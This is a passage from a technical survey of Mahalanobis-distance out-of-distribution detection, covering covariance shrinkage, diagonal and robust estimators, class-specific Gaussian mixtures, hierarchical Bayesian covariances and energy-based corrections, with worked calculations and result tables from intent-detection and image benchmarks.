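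An input with deviations of 2, 1, 0 and 0 along these directions scores 2 with the pseudoinverse and 2.05 with shrinkage. If the deviations are 2, 1, 1 and 1, the pseudoinverse still gives 2, but shrinkage gives 18.05.

The pseudoinverse gives the missing directions no weight, while shrinkage gives them more weight than any others. Reducing the shrinkage intensity widens this difference because it increases the weight of each missing direction, which is 800 at an intensity of 0.001.

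Ledoit and Wolf worked out in 2004 how to choose the intensity from the training data. Their aim is to minimize the expected squared error of the whole matrix, summed over its entries. Let $\Sigma$ be the true covariance and treat $\bar\lambda$ as known. The estimate $\hat\Sigma$ is right on average, so the error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl\lVert\hat\Sigma_\alpha-\Sigma\bigr\rVert^2 = (1-\alpha)^2\,b^2+\alpha^2a^2, \qquad b^2=\mathbb{E}\bigl\lVert\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\bigr\rVert^2,\quad a^2=\bigl\lVert\bar\lambda I-\Sigma\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

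Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\alpha^{*}=\frac{b^2}{a^2+b^2}.$$

The best shrinkage intensity increases with the noise in the covariance estimate and decreases as the true covariance $\Sigma$ gets farther from a multiple of the identity. Since $\Sigma$ is unknown, the Ledoit–Wolf method uses the data to estimate both the noise and this distance.

The best intensity depends strongly on how unequal the variances are. For Gaussian data, $b^2$ is $(\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)^2)/n$. Suppose there are 60 examples and 768 features with an average variance of 1. If half the directions have variance 1.5 and the rest 0.5, the best intensity is 0.98, so the method almost discards the estimated covariance. If instead ten directions have variance 70 and the others about 0.09, the best intensity is 0.18. With 30,000 examples, the two intensities fall to 0.09 and 0.0004.

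The Ledoit–Wolf criterion is not quite suited to detection, however, because it measures error in the covariance, which comes mostly from the large eigenvalues. The Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse covariance, which depends most on the small eigenvalues. In the example with ten dominant directions, a direction missing from the sample gets a variance of about 0.18, twice the true value, so it gets half the weight it should in the distance.

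A simpler option is to set every off-diagonal entry of the covariance matrix to zero. The distance is then a sum of squared deviations, each divided by the variance of its feature. With 768 features, this requires estimating 768 numbers instead of 295,296, and the matrix is invertible as long as every feature varies in the training data.

However, the diagonal estimator discards all correlations. In the two-feature example from the first section, both variances are 5 and the covariance is 4. The full matrix gives (4, 4) a score of 3.56 and (2, −2) a score of 8. The diagonal estimator gives them 6.4 and 1.6, which reverses their order.

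### Five sentences per intent

Talur, Smirnov and Missault tested these estimators on chatbots and voice assistants in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2023). An intent is what the user wants, such as setting an alarm, and the detector has to flag requests that match none of the intents in training. The paper has a 2023 copyright, but they posted it only in September 2026. It builds on *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021), which got state-of-the-art results from the Mahalanobis detector with plentiful training data.

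Talur and colleagues began with an experiment that separates the quality of the features from the quality of the covariance estimate. They trained RoBERTa on 60 sentences, five for each of the 12 intents in the ROSTD dataset. For the same trained network, they then computed the covariance either from those 60 sentences, using a pseudoinverse, or from the roughly 30,000 sentences in the full training set, which would not be available in practice.

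When the covariance was estimated from 60 sentences, AUROC was 84.98% and FPR95 was 75.4%. With 30,000 sentences, AUROC rose to 98.92% and FPR95 fell to 4.9%. In the earlier work, a network trained on the full dataset had reached an AUROC of 99.8%. Nearly all of the gap between 84.98% and 99.8% therefore came from the covariance estimate rather than the features.

Talur and colleagues conclude that a non-invertible matrix contributes to the poor performance. Their results suggest that invertibility matters less than the number of directions the sample covers. AUROC rose steeply up to about 400 sentences, even though the matrix is still singular at that point because there are 768 features, and rose only modestly afterwards.

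They then compared estimators that use only the few training sentences available. The shrinkage intensity was fixed at 0.1 without tuning, and each AUROC is an average over 20 random choices of training sentences. SNIPS is another intent dataset, with five intents used for training and two as OOD. ROSTD-coarse merges the ROSTD intents into three, and CLINC150 has 150 intents. The last column shows the energy score, a detector that uses only the network's class scores.

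| Dataset | Sentences per intent | Total sentences | Pseudoinverse | Diagonal | Shrinkage | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD-coarse | 5 | 15 | 71.4% | 94.8% | 94.9% | 93.4% |
| SNIPS | 5 | 25 | 76.6% | 90.5% | 90.2% | 88.9% |
| ROSTD-coarse | 10 | 30 | 87.2% | 96.0% | 96.5% | 95.4% |
| SNIPS | 10 | 50 | 85.3% | 90.6% | 90.7% | 89.8% |
| ROSTD | 5 | 60 | 85.1% | 93.9% | 94.4% | 93.9% |
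| ROSTD | 10 | 120 | 94.4% | 96.8% | 97.4% | 97.0% |
| CLINC150 | 5 | 750 | 94.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| CLINC150 | 10 | 1,500 | 96.1% | 95.7% | 96.1% | 96.0% |

The gain from shrinkage depends mainly on the total number of sentences, falling from 23.6 points with 15 sentences to 9.3 with 60, 0.5 with 750 and zero with 1,500. Within CLINC150, shrinkage also helped a great deal when Talur and colleagues kept only a few intents, and it helped less as they added more.

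Choosing the shrinkage intensity by the Ledoit–Wolf method gave almost the same results as fixing it at 0.1. The diagonal estimator, which ignores correlations between features, was never more than 0.6 points behind shrinkage, so correlations estimated from so few sentences helped little.

The Mahalanobis detector with shrinkage outperforms the version without it by much more than it outperforms other detectors. On ROSTD with five sentences per intent, it beats the energy score by only half a point, while results vary by about three points between random training sets.

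The CLINC150 results don't fit the noise calculation well. With 750 sentences and 768 features, the smallest nonzero eigenvalues should be extremely noisy, yet the pseudoinverse does almost as well as shrinkage. Pseudoinverse software often treats very small eigenvalues as zero, which may have removed the noisiest directions. The calculation also assumes that OOD inputs differ from familiar ones by a small shift in a random direction, and real OOD requests may differ in a more consistent way.

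Shrinkage does not reduce noise in the class means. When a mean is estimated from five sentences, its squared error in every direction averages one-fifth of the class variance, which adds 20% to the average squared distance of a new in-distribution sentence. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* reports that a version with a single mean for all the training data degrades less when data are scarce. One would expect this, since that mean is averaged over every sentence.

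### Shrinkage on images

Rippel and colleagues used Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage from the start, because some of their feature spaces had more dimensions than there were training images. Accounting for correlations between features greatly improved detection on factory images. At the best layer of an EfficientNet-B4, the average AUROC was 82.9% for Euclidean distance to the mean, 85.1% with the diagonal estimator and 96.7% with the full covariance and shrinkage. The diagonal estimator is therefore not a safe general substitute for the full covariance, despite its good results on intents.

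Rippel and colleagues' main comparisons don't include an unshrunk covariance, so they don't show how much of the 96.7% is due to shrinkage. Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila later ran the same detector in 73 experiments on photographs, medical scans and factory images (*Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2021). They kept the shrinkage but found it had "limited impact" on overall performance.

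These findings are compatible. Many of the 73 experiments have far more training images than the intent experiments have sentences. Ten of them, for instance, each use a single CIFAR-10 class, with 5,000 training images, as the familiar inputs. An average over all 73 experiments can hide a large effect on the smallest datasets, and Doorenbos and colleagues give no figures that would show whether it does.

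### Dropping the weak directions

Another remedy is to discard the directions of smallest variance and compute the distance in the rest. In *ReMaD* (October 2026), Bolluyt and Comaniciu apply this to three CLIP-type image models without further training. They argue that a model trained on very broad data has many features that a particular task doesn't use, and that the Mahalanobis distance magnifies the noise in them.

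Their method sorts the eigenvalues of the shared covariance from largest to smallest and keeps just enough directions to account for 95% or 99% of the variance. It uses 99% if the last eigenvalue needed to reach 95% is less than 1% of the largest, and 95% otherwise. For example, with eigenvalues 80, 15, 4, 0.9 and 0.1, the first two account for 95% of the variance. Because 15 is more than 1% of 80, the method keeps those two directions and ignores the other three.

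On ImageNet, this raised the three models' far-OOD AUROC by 4.9 to 7.8 points and their near-OOD AUROC by 1.7 to 3.1 points. The changes were about a point or less when the in-distribution data was CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or a set of tumour images. In one case AUROC fell, from 98.6% to 98.3%, for the original CLIP model on far-OOD detection with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data.

Sampling noise can hardly explain the large gains on ImageNet. The models have at most 768 features, and Bolluyt and Comaniciu used the full training set, so even the smallest eigenvalues should be accurate. More likely, the discarded directions carried little information about OOD images and obscured how they differ from in-distribution images in the remaining directions, as Ren and colleagues found with CIFAR-100. If so, discarding them corrects the model rather than the covariance estimate. Bolluyt and Comaniciu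 leave the few-example setting to future work.

On other networks, most of the signal is in the weak directions. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's CIFAR-10 result, the 503 weakest of 512 directions detected house numbers better than the nine strongest. On Rippel and colleagues' factory images, discarding the directions that held the last 1% of the variance lowered AUROC from 96.7% to 93.4%, and discarding those that held the last 5% lowered it to 87.1%. Keeping only the directions that held the last 1% gave an AUROC of 96.1%. Keeping only those that held the last 0.01%, an average of 16 out of 272, still gave 89.6%.

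Doorenbos and colleagues explain this with the idea of an invariant, a property that all the training images share. If every training image shows a white pentagon on a black background, a red pentagon should count as OOD even if red is an ordinary colour elsewhere. They look for functions of the form $g(z) = a^{\top}z + b$, with $a$ of length 1, that are as close to zero as possible on the training features. In the best one, $a$ points in the direction of smallest variance; in the next best, it points in the direction of second-smallest variance, and so on. Dividing each function's squared value at a test input by its average square in training, then adding the results, gives the squared Mahalanobis distance.

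With few examples, though, many invariants are accidental. The features of any 60 sentences have zero variance in at least 709 of 768 directions, and we can't tell from the sample which of these directions would stay constant for the next sentence. Dropping the low-variance directions removes the real invariants along with the accidental ones. Shrinkage keeps them all but limits the weight of each, so it is safer when we don't know which directions carry the OOD signal.

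### Outliers and heavy tails

Talur and colleagues call shrinkage and the diagonal estimator "robust", but shrinkage does not resist outliers, which is what the word usually means in statistics. Suppose a feature has variance 1 in 99 examples. Adding a mislabelled example 30 units from their mean raises the estimated variance to about 10, and shrinkage with an intensity of 0.1 retains nine-tenths of that estimate.

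The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimator avoids this by fitting the mean and covariance to only part of the data. It looks for the subset of a given size whose covariance has the smallest determinant, meaning the most compact one. Checking every subset would take too long, so the standard algorithm starts from a random one. It computes every example's Mahalanobis distance from that subset's mean, keeps the closest examples as the new subset, and repeats until the determinant stops falling.

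Lee, Yun and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels*, applied MCD to each class and then pooled the results into a shared covariance. They keep about $(N_c+d+1)/2$ of the $N_c$ examples in a class. In theory, this withstands corruption of up to

$$\frac{\lfloor (N_c-d+1)/2\rfloor}{N_c}$$

of the class, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 5,000 examples and 512 features, the limit is about 45%. With 1,300 examples and 1,024 features, roughly the case of an ImageNet class, it is about 11%. With five examples, the method cannot run at all. MCD therefore needs more data than the ordinary estimate, whereas shrinkage exists to cope with less.

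Lee, Yun and colleagues tested classification accuracy, not OOD detection. They trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 after randomly changing 60% of the labels, then classified test images using Gaussians fitted to the features. Accuracy was 60.1% with the ordinary estimates and 67.7% with MCD, which reduces the influence of outliers such as mislabelled examples. With clean labels, accuracy was 94.2% for both.

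Heavy tails are a different problem from wrong labels. In the random-radius model of the second section, each deviation from the class mean is $z = Rg$, where $g$ is Gaussian and $R$ is a separate scale for each image. As the number of examples grows, the ordinary estimate converges to the covariance of $g$ multiplied by the average of $R^2$, and a robust estimate converges to the same covariance multiplied by a different constant. This constant rescales every score equally, so it doesn't affect AUROC or FPR95.

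A robust estimator can still help with heavy tails when data are limited, because a few extreme examples make the ordinary estimate noisy. Tyler's estimator is designed for this situation. It is the matrix $V$ that satisfies

$$V=\frac{d}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{z_iz_i^{\top}}{z_i^{\top}V^{-1}z_i},$$

with its overall scale fixed in advance. The numerator and denominator both contain $R_i^2$, so the scale of each example cancels. In practice, one starts with the identity, computes the right-hand side, and repeats until the matrix stops changing. Like MCD, it needs more examples than features.

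Tyler's estimator and length normalization both remove the effect of each example's scale on the covariance, but normalization also rescales the test input. With Tyler's estimator, a familiar image with a large $R$ still gets a large score, so the threshold must be high enough to accept it. Tyler's estimator doesn't appear to have been tested directly as an OOD detector on deep features.

Researchers have tested MCD a few times, mostly in combination with dimension reduction. Yoo and colleagues used both to detect adversarial texts, in which an attacker has swapped words to fool a classifier. They reduced the 768 features to 100 with kernel PCA, a nonlinear version of principal component analysis, then fitted the Gaussians with MCD. Averaged over 22 combinations of dataset, attack and model, AUROC was 89.6% with neither, 92.9% with kernel PCA alone and 93.8% with both, so most of the gain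 came from the dimension reduction. Adversarial texts also differ from typical OOD inputs because the attacker has chosen them to cross a class boundary.

PCA plus MCD did worse on actual OOD inputs. *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models* (Vazhentsev, Tsvigun et al., 2023) compared it with the plain Mahalanobis distance on models for translation, summarization and question answering. The plain distance was usually better, by a wide margin in question answering. In summarization, the combined method failed on one dataset where the plain distance gave the best results. The comparison doesn't show whether MCD or the loss of directions was responsible, but the experiments on factory images make the lost directions a plausible cause.

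Results are mixed on the related task of abstention, where a classifier declines to answer when its uncertainty is high. The aim is to avoid wrong answers rather than to find OOD inputs. In *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025), the plain distance gave the best results on two of the five mental-health datasets, and a hybrid of softmax confidence and the MCD-based score did best on a third.

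Shrinkage and normalization should work well together, because they address different problems. Normalization removes much of the variation in scale between examples, which should also make the covariance estimate less noisy and reduce the shrinkage needed. Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the combination in *COMBOOD*, where they add a constant $K$ to the diagonal of the covariance. Apart from an overall factor, this is shrinkage with intensity $K/(K+\bar\lambda)$. They recommend $K = 1$ for features standardized to variance 1, which corresponds to an intensity of 0.5, but they compared values of $K$ on test sets.

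Their best results with this distance came from the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer. On length-normalized penultimate features, they report that it was slower to compute and didn't improve results. This is weak evidence against combining normalization with shrinkage, since they don't compare normalized features with and without shrinkage. The scale of the features may also have been a problem. The variances of a set of vectors of length 1 add up to at most 1, so with 512 features they average at most 1/512. Unless the features are standardized again after normalization, adding 1 to the diagonal amounts to a shrinkage intensity above 0.998, which makes the distance practically Euclidean.

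## Class-specific Gaussians and mixture models

If classes differ in covariance, a detector can use a separate covariance matrix for each class. This multiplies the number of covariance entries by the number of classes, with no extra data to estimate them from. Class-specific covariances often improved detection on small image datasets, but in the largest test on ImageNet they did worse than the maximum softmax probability.

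### Three models with one name

Researchers use the name "Gaussian mixture" for three different models of the features. Write $\mathcal N(z;\mu,\Sigma)$ for the Gaussian density at a feature vector $z$, and $\pi_c$ for the share of class $c$ in the training data. The model behind the Mahalanobis detector is itself a mixture, with one Gaussian per class and a shared covariance:

$$p(z)=\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal N(z;\hat\mu_c,\hat\Sigma).$$

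Giving each class its own covariance $\hat\Sigma_c$ changes this to

$$p(z)=\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal N(z;\hat\mu_c,\hat\Sigma_c).$$

A within-class mixture is more flexible still, because it describes each class by several Gaussians with weights $w_{ck}$ that add up to one:

$$p(z\mid c)=\sum_k w_{ck}\,\mathcal N(z;m_{ck},S_{ck}).$$

For any of these models, a detector can take minus twice the log-density under each class, drop the constants and keep the smallest value. With a shared covariance, this is the minimum Mahalanobis distance. With class covariances, it is

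$$s(x)=\min_c\Bigl[(\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c)^{\top}\hat\Sigma_c^{-1}(\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c)+\log\det\hat\Sigma_c\Bigr],$$

and with a within-class mixture it is

$$s(x)=\min_c\Bigl[-2\log\sum_k \frac{w_{ck}}{\sqrt{\det S_{ck}}}\,e^{-D_{ck}(x)/2}\Bigr],$$

where $D_{ck}(x)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to component $k$ of class $c$. Some detectors sum the densities over all classes instead of using only the best class.

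### The log-determinant

The term $\log\det\hat\Sigma_c$ measures how spread out a class is. A wide Gaussian has a lower peak than a narrow one, because both have a total probability of one. With a shared covariance the term is the same for every class, so the Mahalanobis detector can omit it. Ahuja and colleagues point out that the distance alone is not enough when the covariances differ.

In the earlier one-feature example, the tight class has variance 1 and the wide class has variance 9. If their means are ten units apart, a point 2.5 units from the tight mean, toward the wide mean, has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 6.25 to both classes. Its density is three times higher under the tight class, and the log-determinant term accounts for that factor.

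The term also changes which familiar inputs the detector rejects. Each rule below accepts 95% of familiar inputs overall:

| Score | Accepted distance, tight class | Accepted distance, wide class | Total accepted length | Tight members rejected | Wide members rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared variance | 4.93 | 4.93 | 19.7 | almost none | 10% |
| Own variances, no log-determinant | 1.96 | 5.88 | 15.7 | 5% | 5% |
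| Own variances with log-determinant | 2.30 | 5.28 | 15.2 | 2% | 8% |

The full density accepts the shortest total length, so it accepts the fewest OOD inputs if they are spread evenly along the line, but it rejects more of the wide class.

This effect grows with the number of features. With 1,024 features and class variances of 0.9 and 1.1, the log-determinants are about −108 and 98. In both classes, the squared distance from a member to its own class mean averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of 45. The log-determinants therefore separate the two classes' average scores by more than four standard deviations, and nearly all the false alarms come from the wide class, as they do with a shared covariance. Class covariances even out the false alarms only if the detector drops the log-determinant or uses a separate threshold for each class.

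### Fitting the models

Class covariances are easy to fit because the labels show which Gaussian each training example belongs to. In a within-class mixture, however, nobody knows which component an example came from. The usual method is expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating the memberships and estimating the Gaussians. For one class with $n$ examples $z_i$, it works as follows:

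1. Choose starting values for the weights $w_k$, means $m_k$ and covariances $S_k$.
2. Compute each component's share of responsibility for each example, $r_{ik}=w_k\mathcal N(z_i;m_k,S_k)\big/\sum_j w_j\mathcal N(z_i;m_j,S_j)$.
3. Refit each component, counting each example in proportion to its share:

$$w_k=\frac1n\sum_i r_{ik},\qquad m_k=\frac{\sum_i r_{ik}z_i}{\sum_i r_{ik}},\qquad S_k=\frac{\sum_i r_{ik}(z_i-m_k)(z_i-m_k)^{\top}}{\sum_i r_{ik}}.$$

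4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood of the data stops rising.

For example, suppose two equally weighted components have variance 1 and means 0 and 4. A data point at 1.5 counts 88% towards the first component and 12% towards the second.

EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can stop at a local maximum. It can also fail if a component shrinks onto a single example, because its variance then approaches zero and the likelihood grows without limit.

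More components always allow a higher likelihood, so Ahuja and colleagues use the Bayesian information criterion to choose how many to include. The criterion adds a penalty of $\log n$ per parameter to minus twice the log-likelihood, and they choose the number of components with the lowest total. They illustrate the benefit of a mixture with points along the edge of an ellipse. A mixture of ten Gaussians can fit the edge, whereas a single Gaussian has its highest density in the empty middle.

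### Half a billion covariance entries

With 1,024 features, a single covariance matrix shared by all classes has 524,800 distinct entries. Giving each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own matrix raises the total to about 525 million, and each class has only about 1,300 training images from which to estimate its 524,800 entries.

Estimation noise weakens detection even if every class is exactly Gaussian, as the calculation in the previous section shows. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the variance estimates for a class range from about 0.013 to 3.6, so the weights in the distance range from about 0.3 to 80. The noise shrinks the gap between familiar and OOD scores, measured in standard deviations, to 0.46 times its noise-free size.

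Unequal class sizes make this worse. A new member of a class with 1,300 training images has an average squared distance of about 4,850 to its own class mean. For a class with 1,050 images, the average would exceed 40,000, so a single threshold can't suit both classes. ImageNet's smallest class has only 732 training images, too few to give an invertible covariance matrix of this size.

### Results on small images

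Ahuja and colleagues compared all three models on networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They averaged neighbouring values in large layers and then used principal component analysis (PCA) to keep the directions that held 99.5% of the variance, which in some cases removed 90% of the dimensions. The table gives some of their AUROC values for CIFAR-10. LSUN is a set of photographs of rooms and outdoor scenes.

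| Network and layer | OOD set | Shared covariance | Class covariances | Within-class mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, outermost | SVHN | 90.0% | 93.1% | 94.2% |
| ResNet, outermost | LSUN | 79.8% | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| DenseNet, outermost | SVHN | 77.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| DenseNet, outermost | LSUN | 64.8% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| ResNet, one layer in | LSUN | 84.3% | 82.9% | 75.3% |
| DenseNet, two layers in | SVHN | 51.1% | 78.1% | 78.1% |

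The largest gains came from inner layers. Averaged over all tests, including those on adversarial images, class covariances raised AUROC by 1.5 points at the outermost layer and 9.0 points two layers further in. Within-class mixtures did about as well as class covariances on average, but on one ResNet layer they were 9 points worse than the shared covariance. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that mixtures have too many parameters to estimate well. The results in the last row are identical probably because the information criterion chose one component per class.

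Ndiour and colleagues also combined class covariances with PCA. At the outermost layer, this raised AUROC from 92.3% to 96.8% for a network trained on SVHN with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 73.6% to 81.1% on SVHN but fell from 90.6% to 89.4% on LSUN. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the changes were within half a point.

These gains can't all be due to class covariances, because Ndiour and colleagues fitted the shared covariance without PCA. They also used another OOD dataset, Tiny ImageNet, to choose the amount of reduction.

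Their figures show why class covariances were practical here. The outermost layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 512 features, but 29 directions account for 99.5% of the variance. A covariance matrix in 29 dimensions has 435 distinct entries, and each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images to estimate them. An ImageNet class has about a quarter as many images to estimate 524,800 entries.

### Changing the training instead

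If a network maps an unfamiliar image to the same feature vector as a familiar one, any density model fitted to the features will give both the same score. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (Mukhoti et al., 2023) addresses this problem by changing the network so that Gaussian densities work better.

The method uses residual connections, in which a layer adds its output $g(x)$ to its input $x$, together with spectral normalization, which limits how much $g$ can stretch distances. If $g$ stretches no distance by more than a factor $L<1$, then

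$$(1-L)\lVert x-y\rVert\;\le\;\lVert (x+g(x))-(y+g(y))\rVert\;\le\;(1+L)\lVert x-y\rVert .$$

With $L=0.9$, one such layer preserves at least a tenth of the distance between two inputs. This guarantee weakens quickly over many layers, and the distance between two images poorly predicts whether they show the same kind of object. Still, the constraint makes the network less likely to merge different inputs.

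After training, the method fits a Gaussian to each class, each with its own covariance. It needs special training, so it isn't a post-hoc detector. Müller and Hein note that such mixtures have worked in small-scale settings with changes to training, but that attempts to use them post-hoc on ImageNet have failed.

### The result on ImageNet

Müller and Hein tested a Gaussian mixture on the length-normalized features of their 44 ImageNet networks. The mixture's average FPR95 was 56.3%, compared with 34.9% for Mahalanobis++, which uses the same features with a shared covariance. The maximum softmax probability, at 52.7%, also beat the mixture. On NINCO, the averages were 61.0% for the mixture and 42.9% for Mahalanobis++. The mixture had a higher average FPR95 than Mahalanobis++ on every network.

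Their appendix describes the model only as a Gaussian mixture fitted to the training features and scored by log-probability, and cites Mukhoti and colleagues. The model presumably uses one covariance per class, as the method of Mukhoti and colleagues does. With a shared covariance, the results should have been close to those of Mahalanobis++.

Estimation noise is a plausible cause of the gap. If it is the main one, the gap should grow with the number of features, since every network has the same number of training images per class. Grouping Müller and Hein's results by the size of the feature vector shows roughly this pattern:

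| Features | Networks | Average gap in FPR95 (points) | Gap predicted from noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 384 | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| 768 | 13 | 18 | 28 |
| 1,024 | 12 | 21 | 44 |
| 1,152–1,280 | 5 | 32 | 58 |
| 1,536 | 3 | 22 | – |
| 2,048 | 4 | 37 | – |

The prediction treats familiar and OOD scores as two bell curves of equal width. For the networks with 384 features, Mahalanobis++ has an average FPR95 of 41.0%, which implies a gap of 1.87 standard deviations between the curves. Noise from estimating with 1,300 images multiplies this gap by 0.84, reducing it to 1.57 and raising FPR95 to about 53%. The last two rows have no prediction because those networks have more features than images per class, which makes the covariance matrices singular.

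Noise is therefore large enough to explain the whole gap. The calculation overestimates the damage at 768 or more features, perhaps because real OOD inputs don't differ from familiar ones by a small shift in a random direction. Network design also affects the comparison, since all four networks with 2,048 features are ResNets. Among the networks with 1,024 features, the gap ranges from 7 to 34 points, so the number of features can't be the only influence.

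The log-determinant could also contribute, because its effect grows with the number of features too. Random error in estimating it is unlikely to matter, since the standard deviation of that error is only about 1.8 for Gaussian classes with 1,300 images and 1,024 features. The estimates are too low by about 600, but this bias cancels between classes of equal size.

Real differences in spread between classes could matter more. If they caused the gap, the gap should be largest where class covariances differ most. Three networks with 768 features don't fit this pattern. After normalization, the augreg ViT has a deviation score of 0.05 and a gap of 10 points, augreg2 has 0.07 and 22 points, and DeiT3-B has 0.15 and 14 points. Three networks are too few to settle the question, but rerunning the mixture without the log-determinant would be a simple test.

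The implementation may also have left the noise uncorrected. AWS Fortuna's *Source code for fortuna.ood_detection.ddu* is a public version of Mukhoti and colleagues' method, adapted from their code. It adds a small number to the diagonal of every class covariance. It tries zero first, then the smallest normal double-precision number, then $10^{-10}$, $10^{-9}$ and so on up to 0.1, and stops at the first value that produces no invalid log-densities at the class means.

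This makes the covariance invertible but does little to reduce estimation noise. The variances of 1,024 length-normalized features average less than 0.001, so adding $10^{-10}$ barely changes most of them. If a class has fewer images than features, its sample covariance has no variance in some directions, and adding $10^{-10}$ gives those directions weights of $10^{10}$. Müller and Hein don't report how they regularized their mixture. If they used a rule like this one, their result shows that nearly unregularized class covariances fail on ImageNet, but not whether better-regularized ones would.

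### Classes that borrow from one another

A compromise is to estimate each class covariance partly from the class's own images and partly from the shared covariance. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, do this with a hierarchical model, which treats the class covariances as random draws from a common distribution centred on the shared covariance. Apart from a small term for the class mean, the estimate for class $c$ is

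$$\tilde\Sigma_c=\frac{m\,\hat\Sigma+N_c\,\hat\Sigma_c}{m+N_c}.$$

This is shrinkage towards the shared covariance instead of the identity matrix. $m$ acts like a count of extra examples that have the shared covariance. With $m=3{,}900$ and 1,300 images in the class, the shared covariance gets three-quarters of the weight. The model approaches a shared covariance as $m$ grows, and the classes become independent as $m$ approaches zero. Linderman and colleagues choose $m$ from the training data with an EM algorithm that typically takes about ten iterations.

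Their score also allows for remaining uncertainty about the covariance. Averaging the Gaussian density over all plausible means and covariances gives a multivariate Student's t-distribution. Minus twice its log-density is, up to a constant,

$$(\nu+d)\log\!\Bigl(1+\frac{Q_c(x)}{\nu}\Bigr)+\log\det V_c,$$

where $V_c$ is a multiple of $\tilde\Sigma_c$, $Q_c(x)$ is the squared distance computed with it, and $\nu=m+N_c+2$ is the number of degrees of freedom. The score grows more slowly than the distance itself. These tails are too light to match heavy-tailed features, however. For a class with 1,300 images, $\nu$ is above 1,300, and a t-distribution with that many degrees of freedom is almost Gaussian in any one direction. The heavy-tailed example in the second section had five.

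To turn these densities into a detector, they ask whether an input is more likely to come from a known class or a new one. Their model is a Dirichlet process mixture, which always leaves some probability for a class it has not yet seen:

$$P(\text{new class}\mid x)=\frac{\alpha\,p_0(x)}{\alpha\,p_0(x)+\sum_c N_c\,p(x\mid\text{class }c)} .$$

Here $p_0$ is the model's density for an example from a new class, before it has seen any examples of that class, and $\alpha$ controls the prior probability of new classes. Linderman and colleagues prove that this score nearly matches the relative Mahalanobis distance when the classes share a covariance, each class has many examples, and the class means are widely spread. This gives a clearer justification for using the relative distance, as an approximate test of whether an input comes from a new class.

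They also tried two simpler covariance models. They first rotate and rescale the features so that the shared covariance is diagonal, then give each class its own diagonal covariance. The coupled version adds one scale factor per class, because classes with above-average variance in one direction tended to have it in most others. The table shows AUROC for near-OOD and far-OOD images:

| Model | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet, near / far |
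|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.4 / 91.8% | 80.3 / 78.9% | 75.8 / 86.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 / 92.4% | 80.2 / 83.0% | 80.0 / 92.6% |
| Full class covariances | 90.6 / 93.5% | 79.2 / 81.2% | 70.7 / 86.3% |
| Diagonal | 89.1 / 90.9% | 79.2 / 82.9% | 80.6 / 90.9% |
| Coupled diagonal | 88.3 / 90.7% | 78.1 / 79.3% | 81.0 / 90.7% |

Full class covariances performed best on CIFAR-10, where each class has 5,000 images for 512 features. On ImageNet, they were 9 points worse than the relative Mahalanobis distance on near-OOD images, even though they were regularized with the shared covariance. Better regularization alone may therefore not make class covariances competitive on ImageNet.

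Linderman and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. They also suspect that a single number $m$ is too crude because it sets the same amount of borrowing in every direction. When they reduced the ImageNet features with PCA, the full model's detection stopped improving beyond 128 dimensions.

The CIFAR-100 result complicates this explanation. CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per class for 512 features, a lower ratio than ImageNet's 1,300 images per class for 768 features, yet the full model lost only one or two points. The CIFAR-100 features may vary in far fewer directions, as Ndiour and colleagues found for CIFAR-10, or the algorithm may have selected stronger borrowing. Heavy tails could also have harmed the ImageNet fit, because Linderman and colleagues did not length-normalize the features.

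The diagonal models gained at most a point on near-OOD ImageNet images and lost almost two on far-OOD images. They also classified in-distribution images less accurately, at 76.5% compared with 80.4% for the shared covariance.

In a simulation with two features and ten classes, the hierarchical models clearly beat the relative Mahalanobis distance when the class covariances differed strongly. Estimating each class's covariance independently worked well only with enough examples per class. This confirms that sharing information across classes works when the data follow the model, but a two-dimensional simulation is weak evidence about performance with 768 dimensions.

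### Correcting the mixture with a neural network

Class covariances still assume that each class is Gaussian. Another approach keeps the shared-covariance mixture as a starting point and trains a small neural network to correct its shape. Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced a version called HEAT, and Lafon, Rambour and Thome (2024), in *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a simpler one. If $q(z)$ is the density of the mixture, the corrected density is

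$$p_\theta(z)\propto e^{-E_\theta(z)}\,q(z).$$

The network outputs an energy $E_\theta(z)$. A positive energy lowers the mixture's density at $z$ relative to other points, and a negative energy raises it. The OOD score adds $E_\theta(z)$ to $-\log q(z)$. All classes share one network, so it is trained on the whole training set instead of 1,300 images at a time.

Training lowers the energy of real feature vectors and raises the energy of artificial ones drawn from the current model. To draw an artificial vector, the algorithm starts from a random sample of the mixture and repeatedly moves it towards higher density, adding a little noise at each step. Artificial vectors collect where the model puts too much density, so training raises the energy there. A penalty on large energies keeps the correction from overwhelming the mixture.

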